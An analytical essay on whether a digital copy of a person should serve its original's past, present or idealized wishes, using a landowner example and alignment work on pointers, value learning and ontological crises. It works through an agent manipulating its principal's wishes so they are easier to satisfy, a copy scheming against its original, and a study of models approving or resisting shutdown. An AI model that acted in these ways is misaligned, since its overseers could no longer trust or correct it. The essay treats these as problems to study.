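# Whether a loyal copy should serve its original's past wishes, present wishes or idealized interests

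## Copies, originals and what loyalty can attach to

A digital copy of a person would be a mind running on a computer that starts out with her memories, character and aims. Nobody has made one. Philosophers and futurists discuss such copies because software is easy to duplicate, and because someone who could duplicate herself might want helpers whose motives she already knows. Suppose she instructs the copy to be loyal to her. That instruction becomes harder to interpret if she later changes her mind, if someone alters her or copies her again, or if she dies. Should the copy then serve the wishes she had when it was made, the wishes she has now, or the wishes she would have if she knew more and reasoned better?

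The *original* is the person or digital mind who is copied. The *copier* is whoever decides what the copy will value, usually the original at the moment of copying.

The most developed proposal for making such a copy is whole brain emulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe its aim as a computational model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail, whereas a simulation matches only the outputs. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It can reproduce her style and opinions, but asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably make one up, while an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. This matters for loyalty because a diary model of a landowner could repeat her plan to give away her land but would contain little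 of what led her to it, so it would be a poor guide to what she would want once circumstances changed.

Human emulation is still far off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, as of 2025, no method had recorded a whole brain neuron by neuron and spike by spike in any organism. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest brain map to date, which covers the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. People online soon had the map "playing" video games, and Mineault (2026) replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". The map gives the number of connections between neurons but omits, among other things, how strong each connection is and how long a signal takes to cross it. Mapping at this resolution also destroys the brain, and researchers do it after death. An original who outlives her scan is therefore a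 further assumption, beyond emulation working at all.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives an economic reason for wanting loyal copies. A worker could save her state when she is most alert, run a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. Experimenters could train thousands of copies in different ways and keep only the best as a template. Both practices require copies who accept deletion, and copies who care mainly about themselves would rather escape. Copying also offers a way to get trustworthy motives, because every copy begins with the saved mind's "motives, loyalties, and dispositions". The copier can test copies in staged situations and inspect their software before relying on them. Copies may then diverge as their experiences differ, so Shulman proposes that they consent in advance to deletion after a limited time, when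 fresh copies of the same saved state can replace them.

Replacing a copy with a fresh one from the same saved state corrects drift in the copy but not in the original. It may even widen the gap between them, since each fresh copy starts with the loyalties held on the day of saving, while the original keeps changing. This is little problem for Shulman, whose "superorganisms" are groups of emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims rather than for a person who might change their mind.

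### Mara and the four events

Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* describes a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who expects to inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He asks his wife to hold him to the plan in case his ideals fade. In the version used here to illustrate the difficulty, he asks a copy of himself instead.

Mara is thirty and owns a large estate. The leases on it run for another ten years, and when they end she means to give the land to the families who farm it. She is not sure she will still mean to at forty. So she copies herself, gives the copy legal authority to make the transfer, and instructs it to be loyal to Mara. She survives the copying. The story then continues in four ways.

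1. Mara changes her mind. At thirty-eight, healthy and well informed, she decides to keep the estate and tells the copy so.
2. Someone alters Mara. An employer uses a technology that edits motives, and she comes out wanting to sell the land to the employer.
3. Someone copies Mara again. At thirty-eight there is a second copy. It soon disagrees with the woman about the land, and each of them claims to be Mara.
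4. Mara dies at thirty-eight, two years before the leases end.

Only the second event needs technology beyond what copying requires. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) expect neurological technologies that give fairly fine-grained control over human motivation, and interventions that directly reprogram the goals of digital minds. They list employers, governments, criminals, and friends and family among the possible sources of pressure.

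In every version, the leases end and the copy has to do something, even if that is only letting the date pass. If none of the four events had happened, it would give the land away. If Mara changes her mind, the same person has held two incompatible sets of wishes. If someone alters her, her wishes are partly that person's work. After a second copying, there is more than one candidate for the name "Mara", and after her death, nobody is left with present wishes.

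### Values that point outside the agent

Mara could have given the copy either of two values, "give away the land" or "do what Mara wants". On the day of the copying, both lead to the same act, so an observer who watched the copy prepare the paperwork could not tell which one it had.

The first value states its own content, so a copy that holds it can act on it without knowing anything more about Mara. The second is a *pointer-like value*. It refers to something outside the agent, here another person's wishes, and the agent has to find out what they are. The closest idea in the literature is the "compressed pointer" that Abram Demski's *The Pointers Problem* discusses in the context of artificial intelligence. An agent can have the goal of cooperating with human goals before it has a full description of them, so its value function may be much simpler than the human one. Demski describes this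 as having aligned goals without having the same goals. Mara's copy could be in that position ten years on, with the same instruction but no idea what Mara now wants.

The phrase "what Mara wants" is ambiguous, and philosophers use two Latin terms to distinguish its meanings. A forum post, *de dicto and de se reference matters for alignment*, applies them to desires. Jamal says that he wants to marry the prettiest girl in the county. He may be in love with a particular woman and only be describing her. His desire is then *de re*, about the thing, and it stays with her if someone prettier moves in. Or he may be a status-seeker who wants to marry whoever is prettiest. That desire is *de dicto*, about what is said, and its object changes if someone prettier moves in.

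Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* starts with a sentence about belief, "Ralph believes that someone is a spy". Ralph may believe only that there are spies, or he may believe that a particular person is one, and the FBI would be interested in him only in the second case. The entry warns that people have used the labels differently. It separates three conceptions, based on the grammatical scope of "someone", on whether one can swap two names for the same person, and on whether the attribution is directly about the object. It also finds the scope ambiguity in sentences about time, which is the form that matters most for a copy. "What Mara wants" could mean what she wanted on the day of the copying or what she wants whenever the copy acts.

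Under *fixed-aims loyalty*, the copy serves the aims Mara had at thirty, whatever she wants later. Under *tracking loyalty*, it serves whatever she wants when the leases end. Under *idealized loyalty*, it serves what she would want with full information and good reasoning. Once more than one person has a claim to the name "Mara", we must also decide whom it refers to.

A third label, *de se*, covers attitudes about oneself as "me". The standard example comes from Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realized that he was that shopper. He had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he formed a belief he would put as "I am making a mess". A name can't replace the "I", because believing that John Perry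 was making a mess would have stopped him only if he also believed that he was John Perry.

A copy inherits all of its original's attitudes, but any "I" in them now refers to the copy. Mara at thirty thinks "I want to be able to live in my house when I am old". Her copy wakes with the same thought, now about itself. Her wish that the tenants should have the land is unchanged, because it contains no "I". Bostrom and Shulman note that artificial minds with "non-indexical goals", which do not depend on who, where or when the agent is, can simply be copied to create a population of agents with the same motivations.

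An exact copy of a self-interested person seems not to be loyal to her, because it cares about itself just as she cares about herself. Shulman comes close to this point when he considers A, who cares only about her own future selves and makes two successors, B and C. If A cares equally about both, she will want to change them so that they care equally about each other. The forum post raises the same worry about a machine that learns its values from people. Humans care most about humans, and a machine that took on this concern *de se*, as concern for its own kind, would care most about machines. Mara therefore gives the copy her plan for the land just by copying herself, but she has to add its concern for her.

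Some answers to the question depend on how much of the old Mara survives in the later one, so we also need two terms from Parfit. Both are defined by direct psychological relations, such as those between an experience and the memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. *Connectedness* means that such relations hold over time, and it comes in degrees. *Continuity* means that a chain of them holds. If Mara at forty cannot remember some day when she was thirty, she has no direct memory link to that day, but there is continuity of memory if on every day in between she remembered the day before.

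At the moment of copying, the copy and the woman are both strongly connected to the Mara who ordered the copy. Ten years later both are still continuous with her, but their connectedness to her may have fallen by different amounts. A copy that spent the decade in storage could be much closer to her than the woman is. The copy and the forty-year-old woman are related only through this common ancestor, so they are something like what Shulman calls "copy-siblings".

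### Four tests for a reading

A copier choosing between readings of "be loyal to Mara" needs a way to rule some out. The four conditions below bring together worries that different authors have raised. If a reading fails one of them, the copier either cannot coherently install it or cannot know that she has, but this does not make the reading morally wrong.

1. *Guidance.* After each of the four events, the reading still settles what the copy should do.
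2. *Non-interference.* The reading does not reward the copy for changing the original.
3. *Distinguishability.* The copier can tell, before she releases the copy, whether it has this reading or a rival.
4. *Endorsement.* The copier can endorse the reading when she installs it, and can still endorse it later.

A reading fails the guidance test if it gives no answer or conflicting answers. "Do what Mara now wants" seems to give no answer when Mara is dead, and it gives two when two people with an equal claim to be Mara disagree. The test can only rule readings out, since "Sell the land to the highest bidder" gives a definite answer after all four events and has nothing to do with loyalty.

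The non-interference test comes from work on machines that learn their values from people. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, finds that learning future values conflicts with acting on current ones, which gives the agent a motive to manipulate the learning. He also presents an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem. Demski describes a related danger, that a system meant to satisfy human values might change them so they are easier to satisfy.

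Some invented numbers show how this could happen to Mara. Suppose relatives are contesting the gift in court, and the copy has a 60 percent chance of getting the transfer through. It also has a 90 percent chance of persuading Mara to want to leave things as they are, a wish it can satisfy with certainty. If the copy values only the fulfillment of whatever wishes Mara has when the leases end, going straight for the transfer scores 0.6. Trying persuasion first, and falling back on the transfer if persuasion fails, scores 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.6) = 0.96. The copy would choose persuasion simply by pursuing what it values as well as it can, without disliking the tenants or deceiving itself about its duty. A copy that served the wishes of the thirty-year-old would gain nothing from talking Mara out of them. But if the living Mara could still block the transfer, that copy would also have a reason to interfere,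 by keeping her from changing her mind.

The readings are hard to tell apart because they agree until one of the four events occurs. If the copier only watches how the copy behaves on the day of the copying, she learns almost nothing about which reading it has. Demski reviews the general problem: many different sets of values can fit everything an agent has been seen to do, and a preference for simple explanations does not pick out the right one. The obvious response is to stage situations of the kind Shulman proposes. Mara could tell a test copy that she has changed her mind and see what it does, then restart the same saved state and tell it that she has died, which no employer can do with a human candidate. But if Mara plans these tests before the scan, the copy will remember planning them and may behave well because it recognises the scene, a problem peculiar to self-copying. She would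 do better to have someone else write the scenarios after the scan.

The endorsement test uses two dates because a copier may satisfy it on one and not the other. Parfit's Russian wholeheartedly wants his wife's promise when he asks for it, but later tells her that he releases her from it. Similarly, Mara makes her copy at thirty because she distrusts her later self. This gives her a reason to want a copy that will ignore her at forty, when she may well object.

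Later approval is also weaker evidence than it looks. Bostrom and Shulman point out that people may fail to foresee the drawbacks of a change to their motives and then be unwilling to reverse it, because their new motives lead them to want to keep it. If the employer's alteration leaves Mara content with it, her contentment is poor evidence about whether the copy should go along with it. As one safeguard, they suggest having earlier saved states of a digital mind review the effects of later changes and approve or veto them. Mara could keep such a state from the day of the copying. It would be a good judge of what the employer did to her, but much less neutral about an honest change of mind, since it preserves her thirty-year-old self, who is one of the two parties to that dispute.

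## Three readings of an instruction to serve the original

The instruction "serve Mara's wishes" does not specify whose wishes count or from when. "Mara" may refer only to the woman who went in for the scan or, like a job title, to whoever now counts as the original.

These choices are independent, and ordinary duties combine them in different ways. An executor follows the wishes that one particular person had when she signed her will. A carer who asks a patient each morning what she would like also serves one particular person, but follows her current wishes. A soldier who swears to obey the president must also obey the next president, and follow whatever orders that president gives. The remaining combination, serving the present holder of a position according to his or her wishes on some past date, sounds perverse, and nobody asks soldiers, for example, to follow the orders that today's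 president would have given ten years ago.

Some notation, introduced here for convenience, keeps the choices apart. Let u(x, s, w) stand for how good outcome w is by the wishes that person x has at time s. The copy tries to bring about outcomes that score well, and each reading puts something different in the brackets:

- Fixed-aims loyalty: u(Mara, copying time, w)
- Tracking loyalty: u(whoever the pointer now picks out, now, w)
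- Idealized loyalty: u*(Mara, base time, w)

The scale u* is the idealized version of u, starting from the wishes Mara has at a chosen base time. Working it out is a separate, hard problem.

Tracking loyalty has two versions, because the copy can keep serving one woman or serve whoever holds the position of "original". Fixed-aims loyalty needs this distinction only if the position can pass to an outsider, such as someone who buys the estate. Otherwise, every candidate descends from the Mara who ordered the copy. They were all one person with one set of wishes on that day, so fixing the date also settles whose wishes count.

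### Mara's change of mind

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mara at thirty scores giving away her land at 10 and keeping it at 2. At thirty-eight, she scores giving it away at 3 and keeping it at 10. A fixed-aims copy uses only her scores at thirty and gives the land away, whatever she now tells it, while a tracking copy uses only her scores at thirty-eight and lets her keep it.

A copier might prefer a compromise between the two Maras. Adding their scores gives 13 for the gift and 12 for keeping the estate, but this result means little because the two scales have no common unit. If the older Mara's scores count double, keeping the estate wins by 22 to 16. The copier would have to choose the weights herself, at age thirty.

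What an idealized copy does depends on why Mara changed her mind. If she learned that land taxes would force most of the families to sell within three years, then with full information she would have known this at thirty, so u* may favor keeping the estate even with the copying day as its base time. If she has simply come to like the income, she wasn't missing any facts at thirty, so u* from that base time probably still favors the gift, while u* from thirty-eight may not. Idealized loyalty therefore needs a date as much as the other readings do, and "what Mara would want if she knew everything" doesn't specify one.

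The tax example also shows that a fixed-aims copy can change its methods. The scale u ranks outcomes rather than acts. If Mara at thirty wanted the families to be secure on their farms, and saw the transfer as the way to achieve that, then three years of ownership followed by a forced sale ranks low by her wishes at thirty. A fixed-aims copy that found out about the taxes would look for another method and might well agree with the older Mara. The two readings lead to different actions when her ends change, or when the copier has written down a method ("transfer the deeds") instead of the end it served.

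People also have wishes about which of their wishes should count. Mara at thirty might want the copy to follow her later wishes if she reaches them calmly and without pressure. That preference is one of her wishes at the time of copying, so a fixed-aims copy would follow the older Mara in those circumstances. A tracking copy could likewise carry out the old plan if Mara at thirty-eight tells it to stick to what she decided at thirty. But if each Mara wanted only whatever the other wanted, the copy would have nothing to do under either reading, so some of her wishes have to be about the land itself.

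### Mistaking a wish and outliving it

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, uses the terms *de re* and *de dicto* for something else in a well-known definition of AI alignment. He calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, when it is trying to do what H wants it to do, and he specifies that he means this *de dicto*. In his example, the AI thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H really prefers oranges. Christiano calls this behavior aligned because the AI is trying to do what H wants, even though buying apples is not what H wants.

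In this story, H preferred oranges all along, and the AI has a false belief about u(H, now, w). Suppose instead that H preferred apples on Monday and prefers oranges on Tuesday, and that the AI knows both. It has no mistake to correct, but it still has to decide which day's preference to serve. We cannot predict what it will buy just from knowing that it is aligned *de dicto* in Christiano's sense.

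The two uses are easy to confuse because a "*de dicto*" agent in either sense looks past a particular list of things to the person who wanted them. Christiano's term is about whether the agent would correct an error. In the question about Mara, the term is about whether the copy would follow a change. An agent can do one without the other, as three possible copies of Mara show:

| What the copy values | Corrects an error about the wish at copying | Follows a later change |
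|---|---|---|
| "The families get the land" | No | No |
| "What Mara wanted on the day of the copying" | Yes | No |
| "What Mara wants now" | Only if she still has that wish | Yes |

Suppose the copy finds a letter from the week of the scan, in which Mara explains that she never meant the gift to include the north field, which a company leases. A copy that values only the families' getting the land has no reason to care about the letter. A copy that values what Mara wanted at the time of the scan will leave the field out, and will still ignore anything she says at thirty-eight. Both copies are *de re* about Mara's wishes in the sense used here, but the second better serves the woman who made it.

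Howard describes a similar gap in *Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right*. "Jules wants to eat a Big Kahuna burger" may mean that Jules wants a particular burger in front of him, or that he has heard of Big Kahuna burgers and wants one under that name. It may also mean that he wants any burger of a certain kind, without thinking of that kind as Big Kahuna. The copy that just wants the families to have the land is like Jules in the third case. We could truthfully say that it wants what Mara wanted, although its desire doesn't involve any thought of Mara.

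Error is probably the smaller problem for a copy. Christiano's assistant has to learn H's tastes from outside, whereas Mara's copy starts out remembering her wishes as well as she does. But the copy is much less able to tell what she wants eight years later.

Christiano's definition also allows more than one reading of "wants". He accepts that an aligned AI may be wrong about what H wants "at a particular moment in time", which suggests present wishes. In later discussion, though, he said that by "want" he meant a hard-to-define idealization, which is closer to u*. Someone who asks for a copy "aligned with me" in his sense has asked for a sincere effort, but still has to say which wishes the copy should try to serve.

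### What copying does to "me"

So far we have assumed that the copy is loyal to Mara. Copying alone does not make it loyal, because any "me" in the wishes it inherits from her now refers to the copy.

In *Selfless Desires*, Nolan (2005) describes two amnesiacs, D and E, who wake up in wards that look identical. Both hear that D faces hours of painful surgery and that E will probably recover smoothly, and each wants not to be D. In one sense they share a desire, but E's is satisfied and D's is not. Just after the copying, Mara and her copy are in this position for every wish they have about themselves.

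The philosopher David Lewis represented such attitudes with what are now called centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world together with one individual in it, who marks the position of "me". Similarly, let v(w, i) be how good outcome w is from individual i's position. Mara ranks outcomes by v(w, Mara). The copying process duplicates v, but the copy applies it from its own position, so it ranks outcomes by v(w, copy). A commenter on Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* compares this to a file offset, a number that locates data on a computer. On a second computer with different files, the same number leads to different data.

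A goal is *non-indexical* if changing the individual in the second place makes no difference, so that v(w, i) = v(w, j) for all individuals i and j. This is why Bostrom and Shulman write that AIs with such goals "can simply be copied". A thousand copies will all rank outcomes the same way, and nobody needs to adjust them afterwards. Copies of an egoist will each have a different ranking, because each puts itself first. Bostrom and Shulman add that the behavior of copies with non-indexical goals provides large datasets for predicting what such agents will do.

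It is not always obvious which kind of goal someone has. Mara's wish that the families should have the land looks non-indexical, but her real motive may be that she does not want to live off other people's rent. If so, her copy would inherit the wish that *it* should not live off other people's rent. The copy owns nothing, so that wish is already satisfied, and it would have no motive to transfer the land. Mara may never have had occasion to find out which motive moves her, because both lead her to sign the deeds when she is the only one acting.

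Loyalty can be indexical. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) defines an indexical goal as one that an agent considers achieved only if the agent itself achieves it. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend does it. The paper suggests that an AI trained to be helpful may likewise want to be the one who helps. A copy might want to carry out Mara's plan itself, which would give it a reason to obstruct a lawyer who could do it sooner and more cheaply. Two such copies would compete for the job. Mara should want a copy that cares whether her wishes are served and doesn't much mind who serves them.

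Lewis thought that all desires are ultimately *de se*. On his account, to want the families to own the land is to want to live in a world where they own it. Nolan objects that many desires also rank worlds in which one never exists. I can want my parents to have been happy together even if they had never had me, and Lewis's version of that desire doesn't cover this case. Even if Lewis is right, Mara's wish about the land survives copying, because she and the copy live in the same world, and the families either own the land in that world or don't. The wishes that cause trouble concern one's place within a world, such as whose house it is or who feels the pain.

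### Learning someone's values and copying them

Phil Goetz, whose forum post supplied the example of Jamal, uses these distinctions to argue that machines may learn the wrong lesson from human values. Goetz has in mind inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what someone values from how they behave. The machine will learn that humans care a great deal about human suffering, and it could interpret this in three ways.

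The *de re* reading is that the machine should care about humans. Goetz finds this implausible as an explanation of human values, since it would be a strange coincidence if people had surveyed all the species on Earth and happened to pick their own for almost everything they care about. The *de dicto* reading is that humans have some feature that makes them worth caring about, and the machine should care about whatever has that feature. Machines might have more of it than humans do. The *de se* reading is that one should care about one's own kind, which for a machine means machines. Goetz thinks this explains human behavior best, because it needs no coincidence and we would expect evolution to produce it.

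The weak step is the move from the best explanation of human values to what the machine itself will value. A machine can correctly conclude that people care about their own kind and still be built to serve people. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes this distinction. A robot that watches people in the morning will learn that they want coffee, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee!" The paper proposes a two-player game in which a human knows the reward function, which depends on a parameter θ, and a robot does not. The robot's payoff is the human's reward, so it tries to learn θ in order to get the human coffee. In the notation above, the robot may learn all about v, but it ranks outcomes by v(w, human). A reader of Goetz's companion post, *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto*, similarly objected that this is not an actual problem for inverse reinforcement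 learning.

The objection works for a machine that learns a person's values by watching her, but not for a copy. The copying process puts Mara's motives directly into the copy, which wakes up wanting coffee for itself. So Goetz's worry is overstated for the machines he was discussing but quite accurate for digital copies of people.

The coffee game also doesn't model change. It has one human and one θ, and the robot's only problem is that it does not know θ. Like the apples and oranges example, it models correcting errors about a wish. To include Mara's change of mind, a modeler would have to let θ vary over time and then specify which θ determines the robot's payoff.

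Goetz also argues that replacing every "us" in human values with a pointer to humans might not reproduce those values, because concerns that all rested on a single "us" would become separate, unexplained facts. The same could happen if Mara's engineers repaired her copy one wish at a time. They might make it care about her house, her bad knee and her reputation, but leave it with no reason to care when she develops a heart condition they hadn't included. It would be better to make a single change to what "me" refers to and let the individual wishes follow from it.

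### Three designs for a selfish agent

To redirect a copy's self-concern, we would need to know how self-concern works. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, describes three possible designs in *Where do selfish values come from?* and finds a flaw in each.

The simplest selfish agent cares about its own perceptions, such as how much pleasure it feels. Dai objects that such an agent is not reflectively consistent, meaning it would want to change its own values if it could. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the agent would like to be the sort that pays. Once it has seen tails, paying gets it nothing, so it refuses.

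Copying produces the same conflict without a predictor. In the comments, Dai imagines an egoist who is about to be copied, after which one of the two will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. Before the copying, the egoist regards both as her future and hopes the chooser will pick the two units. But the chooser, also an egoist, will take the one unit for itself. An egoist who foresaw this would want to stop being an egoist before she was copied.

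In Dai's second design, the agent cares about the world, and its values include a detailed, unchanging description of one individual, who happens to be itself. This agent has no reason to change its values. But humans cannot have started out like this, because we are not born with detailed descriptions of ourselves in our brains.

Dai's third agent begins by caring about everyone. Each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation, until it cares only about itself. This agent also refuses to pay the mugger, so it fails in the same way as the agent that cares about its perceptions.

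The designs give Mara quite different copies. If her selfishness is about perceptions, the copy cares about its own pleasures from the start. If it means she stops caring about anyone who has observed something different from her, she and the copy care about each other for an instant, until one of them sees the clinic ceiling and the other sees a login screen.

The design with the built-in description is more promising. Its flaw was that nobody could have put a description of Mara into her brain at birth, but the copier can put one into the copy. A commenter on Dai's post notes that an agent can be reflectively consistent while caring about the welfare of a particular individual, even one other than itself. A description such as "the person with these memories" fits the copy as well as it fits Mara, so the copier has to include something that only she has, such as her body. The description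 also has to keep fitting her as she changes.

The egoist's reason for changing herself before the scan favors successors who count each other's pleasures equally, as in Shulman's case of the agent who makes two successors. It is not yet a reason to make a loyal copy. A copy that counted pleasures equally would give Mara two units of pleasure rather than take one for itself, but it would also take three for itself rather than give her two. It would treat her fairly, but that may not satisfy someone who wanted a servant.

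### Is a perfect copy loyal?

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* uses brain emulation to argue that a more capable agent can, in principle, be almost perfectly aligned with a less capable one. Scanning someone's brain and running the emulation faster would produce a more capable agent with that person's values. The post concedes that an emulation might scheme against its original, for instance if the original forced it to work. This could happen even if nothing went wrong in the scan, because Mara would resent being forced to work for someone else, and so would an accurate copy of her.

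Until someone changes whom the copy means by "me", then, it will reliably help Mara with whatever she values impersonally but may compete with her for what she wants for herself. Most people have aims of both kinds. Even if Mara cared only about the families, her copy would be loyal to the plan rather than to her.

Redirecting a copy's "me" can change only the "me" that determines whose welfare counts. The copy has to keep the "me" that locates it and guides its actions. Perry had to think "I am making a mess" before he stopped, and a copy needs a similar thought to act. If every "me" in its mind referred to Mara, it would respond to a fire in its own server room by worrying whether she could get out. Whether these two uses of "me" can be separated in a human brain is an open empirical question.

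There is some evidence that training can change what "I" refers to for a language model, and that the model's choices change accordingly. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on plain statements about what "I" means, with no preferences or intentions in the text. They then described another deployment with identical parameters, context, objective and preferences, and asked the models whether it was them. The untrained models answered yes in fewer than 1 percent of responses. Models that had learned "I am my weights" answered yes in 70 percent, and models that had learned "I am my preferences" did so in 83 percent, while models that identified with a single running process never answered yes.

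The answers affected other choices. Models that identified with their preferences approved their own shutdown 84 percent of the time when an identical deployment would take over their work, but only 13 percent of the time when the replacement was unrelated. Untrained models approved it 47 and 58 percent of the time, respectively. The models were choosing among options in hypothetical scenarios, so the results show only what they said they would approve. A language model also differs greatly from an emulated brain.

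Still, the result suggests another route to loyalty, making a copy that regards Mara as itself. Whether this works depends on how the copy defines itself. Hao and Ho's preference-based training told the models that if their preferences changed, they would become a different individual. A copy of Mara with that self-conception would count her as itself only until she changed her mind about the land. It would then stop caring about her but keep serving her old preferences, so the copier would have accidentally installed something close to fixed-aims loyalty. Hao and Ho also trained models to identify with their whole lineage of versions and successors. A copy with that self-conception could still count the changed Mara as itself, but it would have no reason to put her ahead of any other member of the lineage, including the copy.

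Suppose the engineers succeed and the copy ranks outcomes by v(w, Mara). It now wants *her* to be able to live in her house when she is old. But v came from the scan, so it reflects what Mara wanted for herself at thirty. If she later decides she would rather sell the house and travel, the copy, though devoted to her, will try to keep her at home. Redirecting "me" settles whom the copy serves, but not which of her wishes it follows. For tracking loyalty, the engineers must also replace the stored v with a pointer to whatever she wants now.

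We can use logic to find these gaps and show which ways of filling them are equivalent. But we can't use it to decide whether Mara at thirty-eight has the authority to cancel a plan she made at thirty to bind herself, since both sets of scores are equally well defined. Before we can fill in the brackets, we also have to decide whether the woman the employer altered is still Mara. And all the formulas work only if the copy's picture of the world still contains something that corresponds to "Mara". A copy that came to believe there are no lasting persons, only series of overlapping mental states, would have to work out what to put in her place.

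## Ontological crises: when the copy's model of its original no longer fits

If Mara's copy stops believing in lasting persons, it faces an *ontological crisis*, a term used in de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's *ontology* here is its model of its environment. Programmers may state the agent's goal in terms of that model, so the goal may stop being well defined if the agent replaces the model.

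One of de Blanc's examples is an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move. If the agent switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it can't tell which of the new model's states to prefer.

We could avoid the problem by defining the agent's goal in terms of its perceptions, which continue even when its model of the world changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A copy with such a goal would want to receive contented messages from Mara, and it could satisfy that goal by writing them itself.

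### Translating a goal into a new model

De Blanc's method works on models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world enters a state, and the agent makes an observation that depends on that state. A utility function U assigns a number to each state of the old model. The agent then adopts a new model with different states, on which U is undefined.

To supply them, de Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map is probabilistic, so a new state can count partly as one old state and partly as another. Its worth is the average of the old numbers, weighted accordingly:

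U_new(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) · U(s), summed over all old states s

The short way to write this is U∘φ, which means "first apply φ, then U". For example, if a new state counts 70 percent as an old state worth 10 and 30 percent as an old state worth 0, it is worth 7.

φ must depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the new model is the old one with its states renamed, φ should undo the renaming. If the two models are almost the same, φ should come close to doing so.

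The fit is good when each model can stand in for the other. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict what some action will do, and translate the result back, it should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and a state and its translation should lead the agent to expect the same observations. De Blanc measures each mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A computer then searches for the pair of maps, new to old and old to new, with the smallest total mismatch.

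The test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the table below, the middle columns give the map that the search found and what it implies for the agent's goal. The last column adds a different goal for comparison.

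| New cell | Counts as | Worth, if the goal is the right end | Worth, if the goal were the old third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Old cell 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Old cell 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | Old cell 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Old cell 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc allows that one could conceivably want it to stop a step short because the corridor is longer than it thought, which would make sense if its goal had really been "the fourth cell". The method favors the right end because the agent sees the same thing there as before and still can't go any farther.

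Goals about the middle of the corridor carry over less well. De Blanc notes that the two maps nearly undo each other, but this is least true of the new middle cell. Translating that cell into the old model and back returns the same cell only about 28 percent of the time, compared with about 72 percent for each of its neighbors and 100 percent for the end cells.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only finite models, assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors, and needs too much computation for large models. Even in the corridor, the search found several local optima, and the figures above come from the best of ten runs. A copy's model of a person would be much larger than the corridor model. The method is still worth trying on Mara because its main gap is unrelated to size.

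### One original becomes two

De Blanc doesn't discuss copied people, so the following application is a new illustration. Suppose the copy's old model has one Mara, who is either content or discontented with what happens to the land. Her contentment is worth 1 and her discontent 0. In the new model she has two successors, A and B, which makes four states:

| State of the new model | Worth |
|---|---|
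| A and B both content | 1 |
| Only A content | p |
| Only B content | p |
| Neither content | 0 |

It seems natural to count "both content" as the old contented state and "neither content" as the old discontented one. If A and B are structurally alike, swapping them leaves the model unchanged. Since names must not matter, φ has to give the same value p to the two mixed states, in which only one of them is content. But symmetry allows p to be anything from 0 to 1, and with ten successors symmetry would leave nine such numbers open.

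The copy's choice can depend on p. Suppose A wants the land given away and B wants to keep it, so siding with either is worth p. The copy could instead hire a mediator, who has a 60 percent chance of finding a settlement that both like and a 40 percent chance of leaving both bitter, so mediation is worth 0.6. If p is 0.9, pleasing one successor is nearly as good as pleasing both, and the copy takes sides at once. If p is 0.1, it hires the mediator.

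If there is no mediator to hire, giving the land away and keeping it are both worth p, whatever p is. The translated goal assigns a number to every state but gives the copy no reason to prefer either act, so it fails the guidance test.

The fitting criterion requires more than symmetry, and it might well settle on a value for p. But it compares predictions, including predictions of what the copy will observe, so that value can depend on how the copy gathers information. That shouldn't affect how much each successor's contentment matters. Suppose A and B write to the same inbox. If the copy checks only whether there is a complaint, and one unhappy successor is enough to produce one, a mixed state looks just like the old discontented state, and the criterion pushes p toward 0. If the copy instead opens one letter at random, the criterion pushes p toward one half.

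The search might also settle on a map that follows A and ignores B, if that predicts well enough. The mirror-image map, which follows B and ignores A, would fit equally well, so the choice between them would depend only on a label. Averaging the two maps gives p = 0.5, but averaging is an additional rule that someone has to choose.

In Mara's story, one candidate has a body and lives on the estate, and the other runs on a computer. A structural map might favor the woman on the estate simply because she eats, sleeps and ages as the old model predicts. Predictive fit can't settle whether loyalty should follow those likenesses, because that is a question about personal identity.

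### A wrong model or a changed world

The agent in the corridor was mistaken, since there were five cells all along, whereas Mara, on the ordinary view, was one person until someone copied her. Research on belief change makes a similar distinction. As *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) explains, drawing on work by Katsuno and Mendelzon, an agent *revises* its beliefs when it learns something new about a world that has stayed the same, and *updates* them when it learns that the world has changed.

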